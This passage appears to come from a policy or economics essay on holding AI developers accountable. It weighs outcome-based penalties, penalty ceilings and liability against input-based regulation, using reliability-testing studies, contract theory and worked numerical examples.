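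Good evidence about a car's design can considerably reduce the mileage needed to show that it is safe. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) redid the RAND calculation for an assessor who already has some confidence in the cars. Much as in the example of the two developers, they compare two possibilities, that the cars meet their engineers' goal of being a hundred times safer than human drivers or that they are slightly worse than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95% confident that they are at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

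Most of the assurance in the first case comes from evidence about the design, which is an input. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assessor might get such confidence from a relatively simple backup system that can stop the car safely, because engineers can verify such a system by ordinary methods. Current AI models are not simple in this way, although some of the controls around them may be.

Software engineers had faced the same problem much earlier. Critical aircraft systems were commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether testing could ever show that a program met this requirement.

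They consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. An observer must therefore watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it has an even chance of running for another billion. After a more practical test of 1,000 hours, its chance of running for the next million hours without failure is about 0.1%.

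Prior knowledge can in principle make up for limited testing, but it has to be almost as strong as the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and is prepared to test for a thousand. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins. Even if engineers built a program this reliable, nobody would know until it had been in use for a very long time. Aviation authorities instead certified software on the basis of good development practice and documentation.

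Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic conclusion still held after two decades. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but assessors then had to worry about whether the simulation was realistic and whether the software that marked the results was right. They were also unhappy with how some people had used their argument. They saw little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked, and they warned against compliance-based schemes that give companies little reason to learn. Weak outcome evidence therefore doesn't justify any particular list of inputs.

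### Why AI records are thinner still

An aircraft type may fly for decades, while AI developers often replace their leading models within months. In the example, if a model is replaced after six months, a clean record over that time raises the regulator's belief from 50% to 50.1%. The regulator can count the records of earlier models only if it has reason to think the new model is no more dangerous.

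A little doubt about whether a new version is as safe as the old one can greatly increase the testing it needs. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has already covered the 69 million miles it needed when its developer releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original needed. The new version can need more miles than the original because the assessor had strong evidence about the original's design, but has only the weaker assurance that the new version is probably no worse. These are worst-case figures, since the method uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with what the assessor knows.

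Developers release new AI models largely to add abilities, so these models differ from their predecessors in ways that matter for catastrophic risk. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack will have a clean record on cyberattacks whether or not its developer is careful, and that record does not help predict the safety of a successor that can plan one. Engineers have the same difficulty with other new systems. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that old data often represent a changed system poorly, and that there is not enough experience with the new system to correct the data. It recommends asking experts how the changes will affect reliability.

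A regulator might instead judge the developer's methods by how many safe models they have produced. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no previous knowledge of the methods, the expected chance of success after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in a row, the eleventh would still have a one in twelve chance of being unsafe. Even this estimate holds only if each model is an independent trial with the same chance of success, and the regulator can tell that the first ten were safe.

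When an accident happens, it may be hard to know whose carelessness it reflects. In a 2024 law review article, Noam Kolt argues that large-scale harms from AI come from the interaction of technology with organisations, culture and regulation, rather than from a single piece of technology.

Uncertain attribution weakens the evidence from a catastrophe, which is the only strong evidence in an accident record. Suppose each developer in the example also has a 1% yearly chance that investigators will blame it for a catastrophe its own care could not have prevented. A catastrophe attributed to a developer then lowers the regulator's belief that the developer is careful to 36%, compared with 9% when attribution was perfect. If investigators instead fail to trace half of all catastrophes to the developer responsible, each clean year provides only about half as much evidence of care.

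A record can also be clean because nothing has had a chance to go wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a program may pass every test because the tests never include the inputs on which it would fail. An assessor has to rule out such explanations before treating the results as reassuring. Similarly, a developer may have a clean record because no capable criminal has yet tried to misuse its model.

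Successful precautions are also hard to recognise. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that makes a self-driving car brake. If the car stops and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, and their answer depends on how they model the behaviour of the car and other road users. When an AI developer blocks a suspicious user, it is probably harder to reconstruct what that person would have done.

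### Enlarging the sample

Combining the records of all developers would provide more evidence on some questions, such as what average premium an insurer should set or whether the industry as a whole needs more government attention. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so even the combined record grows slowly.

A combined record is also a poor basis for holding any one company accountable. If half the developers are careful and half are careless, the record gradually reveals their average risk of 0.55% a year, but not which developers are careless. Judging each company by the industry's record would weaken its incentive to be careful, because it would pay for all of its own precautions but share the benefit with its competitors.

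Littlewood and Strigini also object to using other products as evidence because, besides the usual error from a small sample, the new product may not belong to the same population as the old ones. Engineers know that the application, the company and the methods matter, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Similarly, there is no obvious way to decide how much one AI developer's year without an accident should count in favour of another.

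The developers' records may not be independent either. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail at different times. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were difficult for every team. AI developers use many of the same published techniques and may be vulnerable to the same attacks. If a catastrophe at one developer meant that each of the others had a roughly even chance of one in the same year, the records of ten developers would provide less information about average risk than those of two independent ones.

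Shared shocks of this kind matter less when the regulator compares developers with one another, as in Holmström's argument for taking competitors' results into account. But the regulator cannot make the comparison until an attack occurs.

Counting smaller and more frequent harms is a more promising way to enlarge the sample. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. Minor incidents would also provide evidence faster for AI. Suppose that a careful developer averages 20 minor incidents a year and a careless one averages 25, and that incidents are independent, so the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution. A year with 20 incidents would raise the regulator's belief that the developer is careful from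 50% to 63%, about as much as 59 years without a catastrophe would.

That calculation depends on the assumption that developers with fewer minor incidents are also more careful about catastrophes. Even with cars, fewer minor crashes don't necessarily mean fewer serious ones. Kalra and Paddock cite a comparison between human drivers and Google's test cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles. It suggested that Google's cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage, but there was too little evidence to draw conclusions about injuries or deaths. The link could be weaker still for AI. A developer may work hard to stop its chatbot from insulting customers, because they will complain, but do little to protect the model's weights from theft.

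A count that mixes different kinds of failure can also mislead someone who is trying to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad describe an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a car's safety monitor, which twice intervened unnecessarily and twice failed to intervene when it should have. They show that an assessor whose log records only "four failures" can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use it conservatively. A public database of AI incidents would have the same weakness if it counted an offensive answer and help with a cyberattack as one incident each.

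Small harms are most useful as evidence of care when the same precautions also prevent large ones. If a developer's monitoring regularly misses minor fraud, it may well miss a serious attack that uses the same kind of account, so the minor cases are worth counting. Near misses are even more worth counting, because they could have become the catastrophe itself.

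## When the penalty has a ceiling

Outcome-based accountability can give a developer a reason to be careful every year, even if a catastrophe almost never happens, provided the penalty is large enough. To a risk-neutral company, a 1% chance of losing $10 billion matters as much as a 10% chance of losing $1 billion. But the penalty has to grow as the catastrophe becomes rarer, and at some point it exceeds what anyone can collect.

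### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose that care costs $50 million a year in the example of the two developers. As before, a careful developer has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year and a careless one has a 1% chance. The regulator wants a penalty *D* that makes care the cheaper choice for a developer that is indifferent to risk. If *p* is the yearly chance that a careful developer has to pay and *q* is the chance that a careless one does, care saves the developer *D*(*q* − *p*) a year on average. That saving covers the cost of care, *c*, if

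*D* ≥ *c* / (*q* − *p*).

A penalty imposed after a catastrophe must be at least $50 million divided by 0.009, or about $5.6 billion, because *q* − *p* is 0.9 percentage points. The auditor in the example fails 80% of careless developers and 10% of careful ones, so a penalty for failing the audit needs to be only $50 million divided by 0.7, or about $71 million.

Although one penalty is almost eighty times the other, they cost a careful developer similar amounts on average. It would pay $5.6 billion once in a thousand years, which averages $5.6 million a year, or $71 million once in ten years, which averages $7.1 million. At the smallest penalty that works, the average is always

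*c* / (*R* − 1),

where *R* is the likelihood ratio *q*/*p*. The ratio is 10 for a catastrophe and 8 for a failed audit, so the catastrophe is slightly the better signal by this measure.

| Signal | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | *R* | Penalty needed | Average paid if careful | Most incentive from a $1 billion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident ten times as common | 1% | 10% | 10 | $556 million | $5.6 million | $90 million |
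| Catastrophe | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | $5.6 billion | $5.6 million | $9 million |
| Catastrophe ten times as rare | 0.01% | 0.1% | 10 | $55.6 billion | $5.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Failed audit | 10% | 80% | 8 | $71 million | $7.1 million | $700 million |

The first three rows differ only in how rare the harm is. The penalty rises tenfold from each row to the next, while the average cost to a careful developer stays the same. If a regulator could collect any sum, penalties would work as well for rare accidents as for common ones.

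Mistakes in tracing a catastrophe to its cause can raise either the penalty needed or a careful developer's average cost. If investigators fail to trace half of all catastrophes, the penalty has to double to $11.1 billion, but a careful developer pays it half as often, so its average cost doesn't change. If every developer also has a 1% yearly chance of being blamed for a catastrophe that its own care could not have prevented, a penalty of $5.6 billion is still enough, but a careful developer pays it in 1.1% of years. Its average cost is then $61 million a year, which is more than the cost of care itself.

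### Harsh penalties for very bad results

Mirrlees argued for an extreme version of this reasoning, in which harsh penalties apply only to results so bad that a careful agent would almost never produce them.

In the simplest case, a careful agent can never produce the result that the principal punishes. In an example from his Nobel lecture, Holmström supposes that the result equals the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. If the principal wants an effort of 5, a careful agent's result always lies between 5 and 6, so any result below 5 proves that the agent slacked. The principal can pay a fixed wage for 5 or more and severely punish anything lower, and an agent who does as asked bears no risk.

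Mirrlees showed that a principal can come close to this even when no result proves carelessness. Suppose each developer receives a yearly safety score. Careful developers average 0 and careless ones average −1, and luck spreads scores around those averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The regulator chooses a cutoff and penalizes any developer who scores below it.

| Penalty applies below | Chance if careful | Chance if careless | *R* | Penalty needed | Average paid if careful |
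|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 3.2 | $146 million | $23 million |
| −3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 | $2.3 billion | $3.2 million |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | 110 | $1.6 trillion | $0.5 million |

As the regulator lowers the threshold, a score below it becomes stronger evidence of carelessness, and the average cost to a careful developer falls towards zero. This is why a harsh enough penalty can motivate even a risk-averse developer, who loses almost nothing from bearing the risk. But the required penalty grows without limit, reaching impractical sums such as $1.6 trillion.

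The result also depends on the bell curve, under which worse scores are always stronger evidence of carelessness. Larger catastrophes may not be stronger evidence, because the size of a loss can depend on the thief rather than the locks, as in Holmström's burglary example. If the likelihood ratio is 10 for catastrophes of every size, reserving the penalty for the largest ones raises the penalty needed without reducing the average cost to a careful developer.

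### A developer that needs no monitoring

For a developer indifferent to risk, accountability based on outcomes alone can do even better. Harris and Raviv (1979) prove this in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* by replacing any contract, however much monitoring it involves, with one that needs no monitoring. Under the new contract, the agent pays the principal a fixed sum, equal to what the principal would receive on average under the old one, and keeps everything else, including the losses. The principal is at least as well off, because it gets the same average without any risk. The agent is also at least as well off, because it could behave exactly as before and receive the same average, and it will change its behaviour only if it can do better.

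If a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, for example, care prevents $900 million of damage a year on average, so a developer that expects to pay for the damage will spend $50 million on care. The regulator doesn't have to know what care costs or how well it works. If a catastrophe would do less than $5.6 billion of damage, the developer would not spend the $50 million, but care would not be worth that much to society either.

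Harris and Raviv find potential gains from monitoring when the agent dislikes risk and the principal cannot observe how much luck affected the result. Under the best contract in their model, the agent receives its normal pay if the monitor judges its work acceptable and a lower fixed sum otherwise, as when an employer dismisses someone. Holmström (1979) thought these monitors were of limited interest because they detect any shirking with some probability, which makes them essentially as good as observing the agent directly.

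The result for a risk-neutral agent holds without such monitors, but only if the agent can bear the whole loss. After a $100 billion catastrophe, the developer would have to pay the full $100 billion.

### A ceiling of $1 billion

Now suppose the developer can be made to pay at most $1 billion. The limit might be a statutory maximum, like those AI laws set for fines, or it might be all the money the developer has. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for the harm it causes.

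A $1 billion penalty after a catastrophe gives the developer a financial incentive to take care worth 0.9% of $1 billion, or $9 million a year. Care costs $50 million, so a developer interested only in money won't take it, though it would still take precautions that reduced the risk just as much for less than $9 million. The developer also has the same financial reason to prevent a $2 billion catastrophe as a $100 billion one, because it can lose only $1 billion in either case.

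The ceiling does not affect the audit penalty, because $71 million is well below it. The regulator can therefore motivate care through the audit penalty but not through a penalty for catastrophe, even though a catastrophe is slightly stronger evidence of carelessness. The difference between the two probabilities, *q* − *p*, determines whether a penalty fits under the ceiling, so penalties work better under a ceiling when they are tied to signals that careless developers trigger often and careful ones rarely.

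In this example, an outcome penalty might be enough for a very large technology company, which could pay $5.6 billion. Very few companies could pay $55.6 billion for a catastrophe ten times as rare. A bond posted in advance guarantees payment up to its own amount, but a developer that could not pay $5.6 billion after an accident is unlikely to be able to post a bond that large.

Rewards would be an expensive way around the ceiling. The regulator could pay the developer for each year without a catastrophe, so that the developer had more to lose by causing one. But raising the incentive from $9 million to $50 million would take a reward of about $4.6 billion a year, and even a careless developer would collect it in 99 years out of 100.

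### Signals that come too late

A ceiling on the penalty can make monitoring necessary where it was previously pointless. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) notes that without limited liability, the principal could sell the whole firm to a risk-neutral manager. Further signals would then have no value. But the ceiling can also make some informative signals worthless. The effect depends on whether the signal arrives while the agent still has something to lose.

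*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2014), an earlier version of the same work, gives an example with an agent whose pay cannot fall below zero. A hard-working agent produces a good result two-thirds of the time and a lazy one a quarter of the time. A separate signal adds information about the agent's effort only after a bad result. A bad result with one reading of the signal is three times as likely from a lazy agent as from a hard-working one, while a bad result with the other reading is one and a half times as likely. Under the informativeness principle, the contract should use this difference. But the best contract already pays nothing after a bad result, so the principal cannot pay less when the worse reading appears.

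The principal could pay a little more after a bad result when the reading is better, but a bad result with the better reading is still evidence of laziness, so the same money gives more incentive after a good result. In general, when the agent is risk-neutral and a floor on its pay is the only constraint, the contract should reward only the results that are the strongest evidence of effort. An extra signal has value only if it helps to distinguish among those results. A second example gives the same answer for a risk-averse agent, so the limit on punishment, rather than the agent's attitude to risk, explains it.

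When there is also a maximum payment, the best contract pays the agent nothing if its output is below some threshold and the maximum if it is above. A signal is then useful only if it gives information about effort when output is at the threshold. Chaigneau and colleagues conclude that a company shouldn't pay to find out whether a catastrophe was due to bad luck or shirking, since its manager is paid nothing in either case. They suggest this is one reason executives' contracts seldom depend on how much creditors recover in a bankruptcy.

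For the same reason, the regulator cannot rely on auditing only after an accident, as the hospital group could to save money. That worked for the group because it could reduce the developer's payment by different amounts depending on what the auditor found. With a $1 billion ceiling and a 1% risk, the regulator already needs to impose the full $1 billion after any catastrophe, so it cannot add to the penalty if an auditor then finds carelessness. An investigation can only spare developers that were careful. Even a perfect investigation would raise the incentive only from $9 million to $10 million a year, because a careless developer would still have only a 1% chance of losing $1 billion.

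If the goal is to make developers careful, the regulator should spend its money on audits in years without a catastrophe rather than on an investigation after one. The investigation may still be worth its cost for other reasons, such as learning how to prevent the next catastrophe.

### Liability, regulation or both

Shavell argues that four considerations should decide between liability and regulation. The ceiling is one, and the chance of escaping suit is another, with much the same effect. If victims can trace only half of all catastrophes to the developer responsible, a $1 billion ceiling provides an incentive of only $4.5 million. Both considerations favour regulation when the potential harm is large and hard to attribute.

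The other two may favour liability. Under full liability, a developer has a reason to use what it knows about its own models, while a regulator that chooses the precautions may choose badly. Administrative costs also tend to be lower under liability when accidents are rare, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to audit every developer, careful or careless, every year. Shavell suggested that societies' choices between the two systems have been broadly rational.

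The example also shows why using both penalties is generally better in Shavell's companion model, where the parties are also indifferent to risk. If the developer pays $1 billion after a catastrophe, the audit only has to supply the remaining $41 million of incentive. The penalty for failing the audit can then fall from $71 million to about $59 million, which reduces a careful developer's average payments from $7.1 million to about $6.9 million. That saving is small, and the better reason to keep the accident penalty is that it also encourages precautions the auditor doesn't check, if they are cheap enough.

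### A contract that shrinks the firm

So far, the developer has faced one penalty in one year. A company that expects to stay in business has more to lose than its present assets, because the principal can also take away its future business. *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) works out the best way to do this when large losses are rare and the principal cannot see how hard the firm is trying to prevent them.

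In the model, a firm earns steady profits but occasionally suffers a large loss, such as from an industrial accident. The principal, who could be an insurer or society at large, bears the cost. The agent who runs the firm is indifferent to risk and starts with no money, so a fine would be useless. The agent can make losses less frequent by taking care, but can't rule them out. The principal and the agent agree at the start on how the agent's pay and the firm's size will depend on the record of losses.

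The agent's stake in the contract is the value of the payments it can still expect. Since it has nothing else, the principal can punish it only by reducing that stake. For each unit of the firm's size, carelessness saves the agent an amount *B* a year and raises the yearly rate of losses by Δλ. Each loss must therefore cost the agent at least

*b* = *B* / Δλ

per unit of size. This is the deterrence inequality again. For a developer that saves $50 million a year by being careless and thereby raises its yearly risk by 0.9 percentage points, *b* is $5.6 billion at full size. The developer must always have at least that much at stake, or the next loss could not cost it enough.

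After each loss, the best contract reduces the stake by exactly this minimum. A larger reduction would leave the agent closer to the point where the principal has to shrink the firm, and shrinking a profitable firm is wasteful.

Pay stops as soon as a loss occurs. The agent then goes on probation, during which it receives nothing but its stake grows as long as there is no further loss. Once the stake is large enough relative to the firm's size, the agent receives a steady income until the next loss. The principal delays pay only because it can't observe how much care the agent takes. If it could, it would pay the agent everything at the start, because the agent is more impatient than the principal.

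Growth also depends on the record. Carelessness saves more money in a larger firm, so unless growth is very cheap, the principal allows it only when the agent has enough at stake. Growth requires a smaller stake than pay does, so a successful firm expands before its managers collect anything. Further losses can bring the stake back below the level needed for growth, and then investment stops too.

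If losses continue, the developer has to shrink. Suppose a developer at full size has $20 billion at stake and suffers three losses in quick succession. The first reduces its stake to $14.4 billion and the second to $8.9 billion. Both exceed the $5.6 billion needed to deter carelessness, so the developer can stay at full size. The third loss leaves $3.3 billion, which is too little, so the principal has to cut the developer to 60% of full size. At that size, carelessness saves it only $30 million a year, and $3.3 billion is enough to deter it.

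The contract almost never closes the firm completely, but the firm may still shrink to nothing over time if it can grow only slowly. If it can grow quickly and losses are rare enough, it may expand without limit. In both cases, it grows more slowly than it would if the principal could observe care.

Years without a loss are weak evidence of care, but they matter a good deal under this contract because each one gives the agent more to lose.

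### Permission to scale

Biais and colleagues suggest using their contract as a regulatory tool, with banks as the main example. Regulators already require a bank's size to be proportionate to its capital, which rises after good years and falls after bad ones, much like the agent's stake. Biais and colleagues argue that managers' pay should also depend on their long-term record, and that it should fall more after a large loss when carelessness is more tempting or harder to detect.

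For an AI developer, size could mean the amount of computing power it may use or the number of customers it may serve. A developer with $1 billion to lose could operate at up to 18% of full size. At that size, care costs $9 million a year, and a $1 billion penalty is just enough to give the developer a reason to take care. To expand further, it would need to have more to lose, for example by keeping profits in the business. An accident would stop payments to shareholders and managers, and further accidents would stop its expansion and eventually reduce its size. Such a rule would be hard on new companies, which have little to lose at first.

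This scheme depends on danger and the cost of care both falling as the developer shrinks. That is reasonable for a chemical company that closes half its plants, but a developer that loses half its computing power may keep its most dangerous model, and protecting that model's weights from theft may cost as much as before. When Biais and colleagues relax their assumption of strict proportionality, the minimum punishment still depends on how much the firm saves by being careless. If shrinking the developer leaves that saving unchanged, the developer's incentive to take care is not restored.

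The regulator also has to carry out its threat to cut back the developer, even though the developer was probably just unlucky and cutting it back destroys valuable business. Biais and colleagues assume that both sides can commit to the contract in advance. A government that relied on the developer's models might find that promise hard to keep.

Even with full commitment, a gradual response may not suit very rare losses. The agent must hold a large stake for a long time, which is expensive because the agent would rather have the money now. Biais and colleagues show that this expense is justified only if the firm is profitable enough. With the risks in the example, and discount rates of 5% for the regulator and 10% for the developer, the developer would have to earn about $14 billion a year after subtracting average harm. If it earned less, the best contract would shrink it after every loss,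 including the first. The required profit rises as losses become rarer.

The scheme breaks down if society cannot recover from the first loss. Biais and colleagues consider disasters such as refinery explosions, after which the firm and the regulator both survive and can try again. After an unrecoverable catastrophe, suspending the developer's pay or reducing the developer's size would protect nobody. Deferred pay could still motivate the developer beforehand, if it had enough at stake and believed that carelessness put that stake at risk. But if the regulator had set the stake too low, it could not correct the mistake afterwards. It would therefore have to detect and penalise carelessness before any harm occurred.

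## The cost of specifying the right inputs

A regulator that penalises carelessness before any harm occurs has to know which practices are careless. Under an outcome rule, it can leave the developer to work out how to prevent harm, since the developer has to pay if harm occurs. Under an input rule, the regulator has to find out for itself which precautions work, describe them clearly enough for an auditor to check, and revise the description as the technology changes. The auditor in the earlier examples failed careless developers 80% of the time, which is possible only if somebody has already worked out what a careful developer does.

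The work of specifying the right inputs usually makes up most of the specification cost. The rest is the loss when the regulator names the wrong input, and for a new technology this loss may be the larger part.

### Naming the wrong measure

Suppose a catastrophe would do $20 billion of damage and a developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year. A regulator can require only one of two safety measures, each costing $50 million a year. One would cut the chance to 0.1%, while the other looks just as sensible but would not reduce it.

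The right measure prevents $180 million of damage a year on average, for a net benefit of $130 million. The wrong one wastes $50 million. If *p* is the chance that the regulator names the right measure, the average net benefit is

$180 million × *p* − $50 million,

which is positive only if *p* is above 50/180, or about 28%. A regulator that is right half the time produces a net benefit of $40 million a year.

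That test is easy to pass for a hazard that engineers have studied for decades, but harder when there are many plausible measures. Requiring more of them doesn't solve the problem, because each one needs a good enough chance of working to justify its cost. If exactly one of three equally plausible measures works, requiring all three costs $150 million and leaves a net benefit of $30 million. If only one of four works, requiring all four costs $200 million, which is more than the $180 million of damage prevented.

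The regulator also has to be more confident if a wrong measure does harm. If the wrong measure took engineers away from useful work and raised the yearly risk to 1.2%, the regulator would need to be right at least 41% of the time. Slight evidence is enough to justify a cheap measure. One that cost $1 million would be worth requiring if it had even a 0.6% chance of working as well as the right measure.

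If the developer already knows which measure works, an outcome rule can avoid the problem. As in the earlier example, a penalty of about $5.6 billion after a catastrophe makes the right measure worth $50 million a year to the developer, which will then adopt it without being told to, and society gets the full $130 million. But if no one can collect more than $1 billion, the developer will adopt neither measure. A mandate is then better than nothing if the regulator picks the right measure more than 28% of the time.

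A developer that isn't sure which measure works needs a larger penalty to persuade it to spend the money.

| Largest possible penalty | Yearly value of the right measure to the developer | How sure the developer must be before it spends $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 million | It never spends the money |
| $5.6 billion | $50 million | 100% |
| $10 billion | $90 million | 56% |
| $20 billion | $180 million | 28% |

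A developer that would have to pay for all the damage applies the same 28% test as the regulator, so whichever of them is more likely to be right should decide. If the penalty is lower, a developer that knows more than the regulator may still do too little. For example, a developer that is 50% sure a measure works and could lose at most $10 billion will not pay for it, even though the measure would be worth $40 million a year to society on average. An outcome rule therefore does better only if the developer knows more and the penalty is large enough to change its decision. AI developers probably do know more than regulators about their own models, but few of them could pay $20 billion.

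### Paying for results when the right action is uncertain

Employers face a similar choice when they decide whether to supervise their staff or pay them by results. In *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2002) describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so head office makes most decisions and pays the Canadian manager a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties the manager's pay to the project's profit.

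The standard model of hidden care suggests the opposite, that the company should rely less on profits in Armenia because they depend more on luck. The evidence that Prendergast surveys gives this prediction little support. Of eleven studies of executives and stock options, three found weaker incentives where risk was greater, three found stronger ones and five found no relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable.

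In Prendergast's model, the agent can work on one of several projects. The agent knows how valuable each one is, while the principal knows only the average value and the spread. The agent also has a slight private preference for one of them. If the principal pays for effort, which is cheap to check, an agent who is free to choose will work on its favourite project. Output is more expensive to measure, but paying for it leads the agent to choose the most valuable project.

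Suppose there are two projects, and their values follow a bell curve around the same average with standard deviation σ. The better of the two will exceed the average by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Paying for output is therefore worthwhile if

σ/√π > *m* + *B*/2,

where *m* is the extra cost of measuring output and *B* is the small benefit that the agent gets from its favourite project. If *m* is $20 million and *B* is negligible, σ has to be above about $35 million. With a third project, the best option exceeds the average by 0.85σ and the threshold falls to about $24 million. The more things an agent could usefully do, the more the principal loses by giving instructions.

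If we treat safety measures as the projects, the model describes part of a regulator's problem well. A developer knows more than the regulator about which measures work and also has its own reasons to prefer some of them. But Prendergast's results depend on output being measured well, and no less well as uncertainty increases. In his example, a surgeon who is paid by how many patients survive avoids risky cases. Colleagues would notice this in a routine operation such as an appendectomy, but might not in experimental surgery, where good practice isn't settled. If measurements of output become unreliable quickly enough as uncertainty grows, the prediction can reverse, and principals should pay for inputs in the most uncertain settings.

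The reversed case seems closer to advanced AI. The technology is new, so the right precautions are hard to specify, but the outcome is also a catastrophe that may not happen for centuries, whether the developer is careful or careless. Prendergast's agent also receives the full value of its output, whereas a developer with limited assets bears only part of the harm it causes. In the lecture notes *Monitoring, Measurement and Risk*, Autor (2003) questions the assumption that inputs are always cheaper to monitor than outcomes and suggests that it depends on context. The assumption is reasonable for rare catastrophes.

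Prendergast also considers the case where output is too expensive to use. In an example with three actions, the principal should name the most promising one when uncertainty is low. When uncertainty is high, it should rule out the least promising action, let the agent choose between the other two, and monitor effort. This second approach is close to a management-based rule with a few fixed requirements.

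### Who keeps the gains

Two older models compare input and output monitoring according to who is the residual claimant, the party that keeps what is left after everyone else has received an agreed sum. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Input versus output incentive schemes*, study agents whose ability the principal cannot see. According to Goodhue and Simon's summary in *Input Control and Information Asymmetry*, the principal prefers to monitor output when the agent is the residual claimant, because able agents then work harder. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, restate this result for a manager who can save costs by investing in capital. Under plausible assumptions, a contract based on the savings is better than one based on the capital.

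Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input versus Output Monitoring*, show that the choice between monitoring inputs and monitoring output depends on who is the residual claimant. If the two kinds of monitoring cost the same, the principal should monitor output when the agent keeps the residual and inputs when the principal keeps it. A principal that can choose both the residual claimant and the kind of monitoring will keep the residual and monitor inputs, because an agent that keeps the residual can profit from its private knowledge. For example, a highly productive agent can pass for an ordinary one, do an ordinary amount of work and keep the extra output.

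When a harm falls on other people, the residual includes the damage to them. A developer that can lose at most $1 billion from a $20 billion catastrophe bears 5% of the damage, and the public bears the rest. The public is therefore close to being the residual claimant, so the result points towards input-based accountability. It would point towards outcomes if the developer were fully liable, because the developer would then be the residual claimant. Neither model covers a loss split between developer and public, but both are consistent with the earlier conclusion that a low penalty ceiling favours inputs.

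These models also fit regulation poorly in other ways. The principal is trying to limit what it pays an agent with private knowledge, but a regulator usually pays developers nothing, and from society's point of view such payments only transfer money between parties. Goodhue and Simon show that a principal always makes more profit by controlling an input, but total welfare may fall because the inputs are no longer used in efficient proportions. A regulator that cares about welfare therefore can't use the principal's profit as its guide.

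*Should We Pay for Ecosystem Service Outputs, Inputs or Both?* (White and Hanley, 2016) is a closer match. It studies a regulator that pays farmers to protect native vegetation, which benefits people other than the farmer. If the regulator knows each farmer's costs, paying for inputs is equivalent to paying for results. If only the farmers know their costs, input contracts are cheaper because they give low-cost farmers less room to pose as high-cost ones. Contracts that use both also perform well, especially when the regulator cannot see one of the inputs.

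However, White and Hanley assume that the regulator can estimate how land and effort improve vegetation. An AI regulator would similarly need to know how much each safety measure reduces the risk of catastrophe. Goodhue and Simon mention that a principal who knows less than the agent about production may specify the wrong input, but they leave this problem out of their model. This literature's case for inputs is therefore strongest where the right inputs are easy to specify, and it offers little guidance for a regulator that doesn't know which inputs to require.

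### Discovery, drafting and updating

The first part of the specification cost is discovering which measure is right. In the example, a regulator with a 50% chance of naming the right measure would gain $90 million a year per developer by finding out for certain. Above the 28% threshold, each extra percentage point of confidence is worth $1.8 million a year per developer. This can justify substantial research, especially since one discovery may apply to several developers.

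The regulator can't discover which inputs improve safety by watching for catastrophes, because they are too rare. Research has to rely instead on evidence from engineering and experiments, which may not reflect what happens in real use.

"Test the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities" is sensible advice but a poor rule, because a developer and an auditor could honestly disagree about whether the developer had followed it. A regulator drafting a precise version has to specify which abilities matter, which version of the model to test, what tools the model may use and how hard the testers must try to draw out its abilities. Adding these details leaves developers fewer ways to do less, but it also gives the regulator more to get wrong.

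The rule also needs updating as technology changes. Suppose the regulator begins with the right measure, but each year there is a one-in-five chance that a change in the technology makes it useless. The chance that the measure still works falls to 33% after five years and 26% after six, by which point the rule is no longer worth keeping. If the yearly chance is one in two, the rule stops being worth keeping after two years. Prendergast makes a similar argument about new companies. Even if managers know no more than the owners, an input contract may need constant renegotiation as the right actions change, whereas a contract based on profit can stay the same.

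Regular review would help, but the regulator often has to learn about better methods from the developers it regulates. If a developer expects the regulator to require any useful new method at the next review, it has a reason to keep quiet about expensive ones. It may be eager to publicise a method that it can use cheaply and its competitors can't.

Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. A regulator can spend less on discovery and updating if it accepts a greater chance of naming the wrong measure. It can also avoid much of the drafting by writing a vaguer requirement and deciding later what it means.

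### When cases are few and dissimilar

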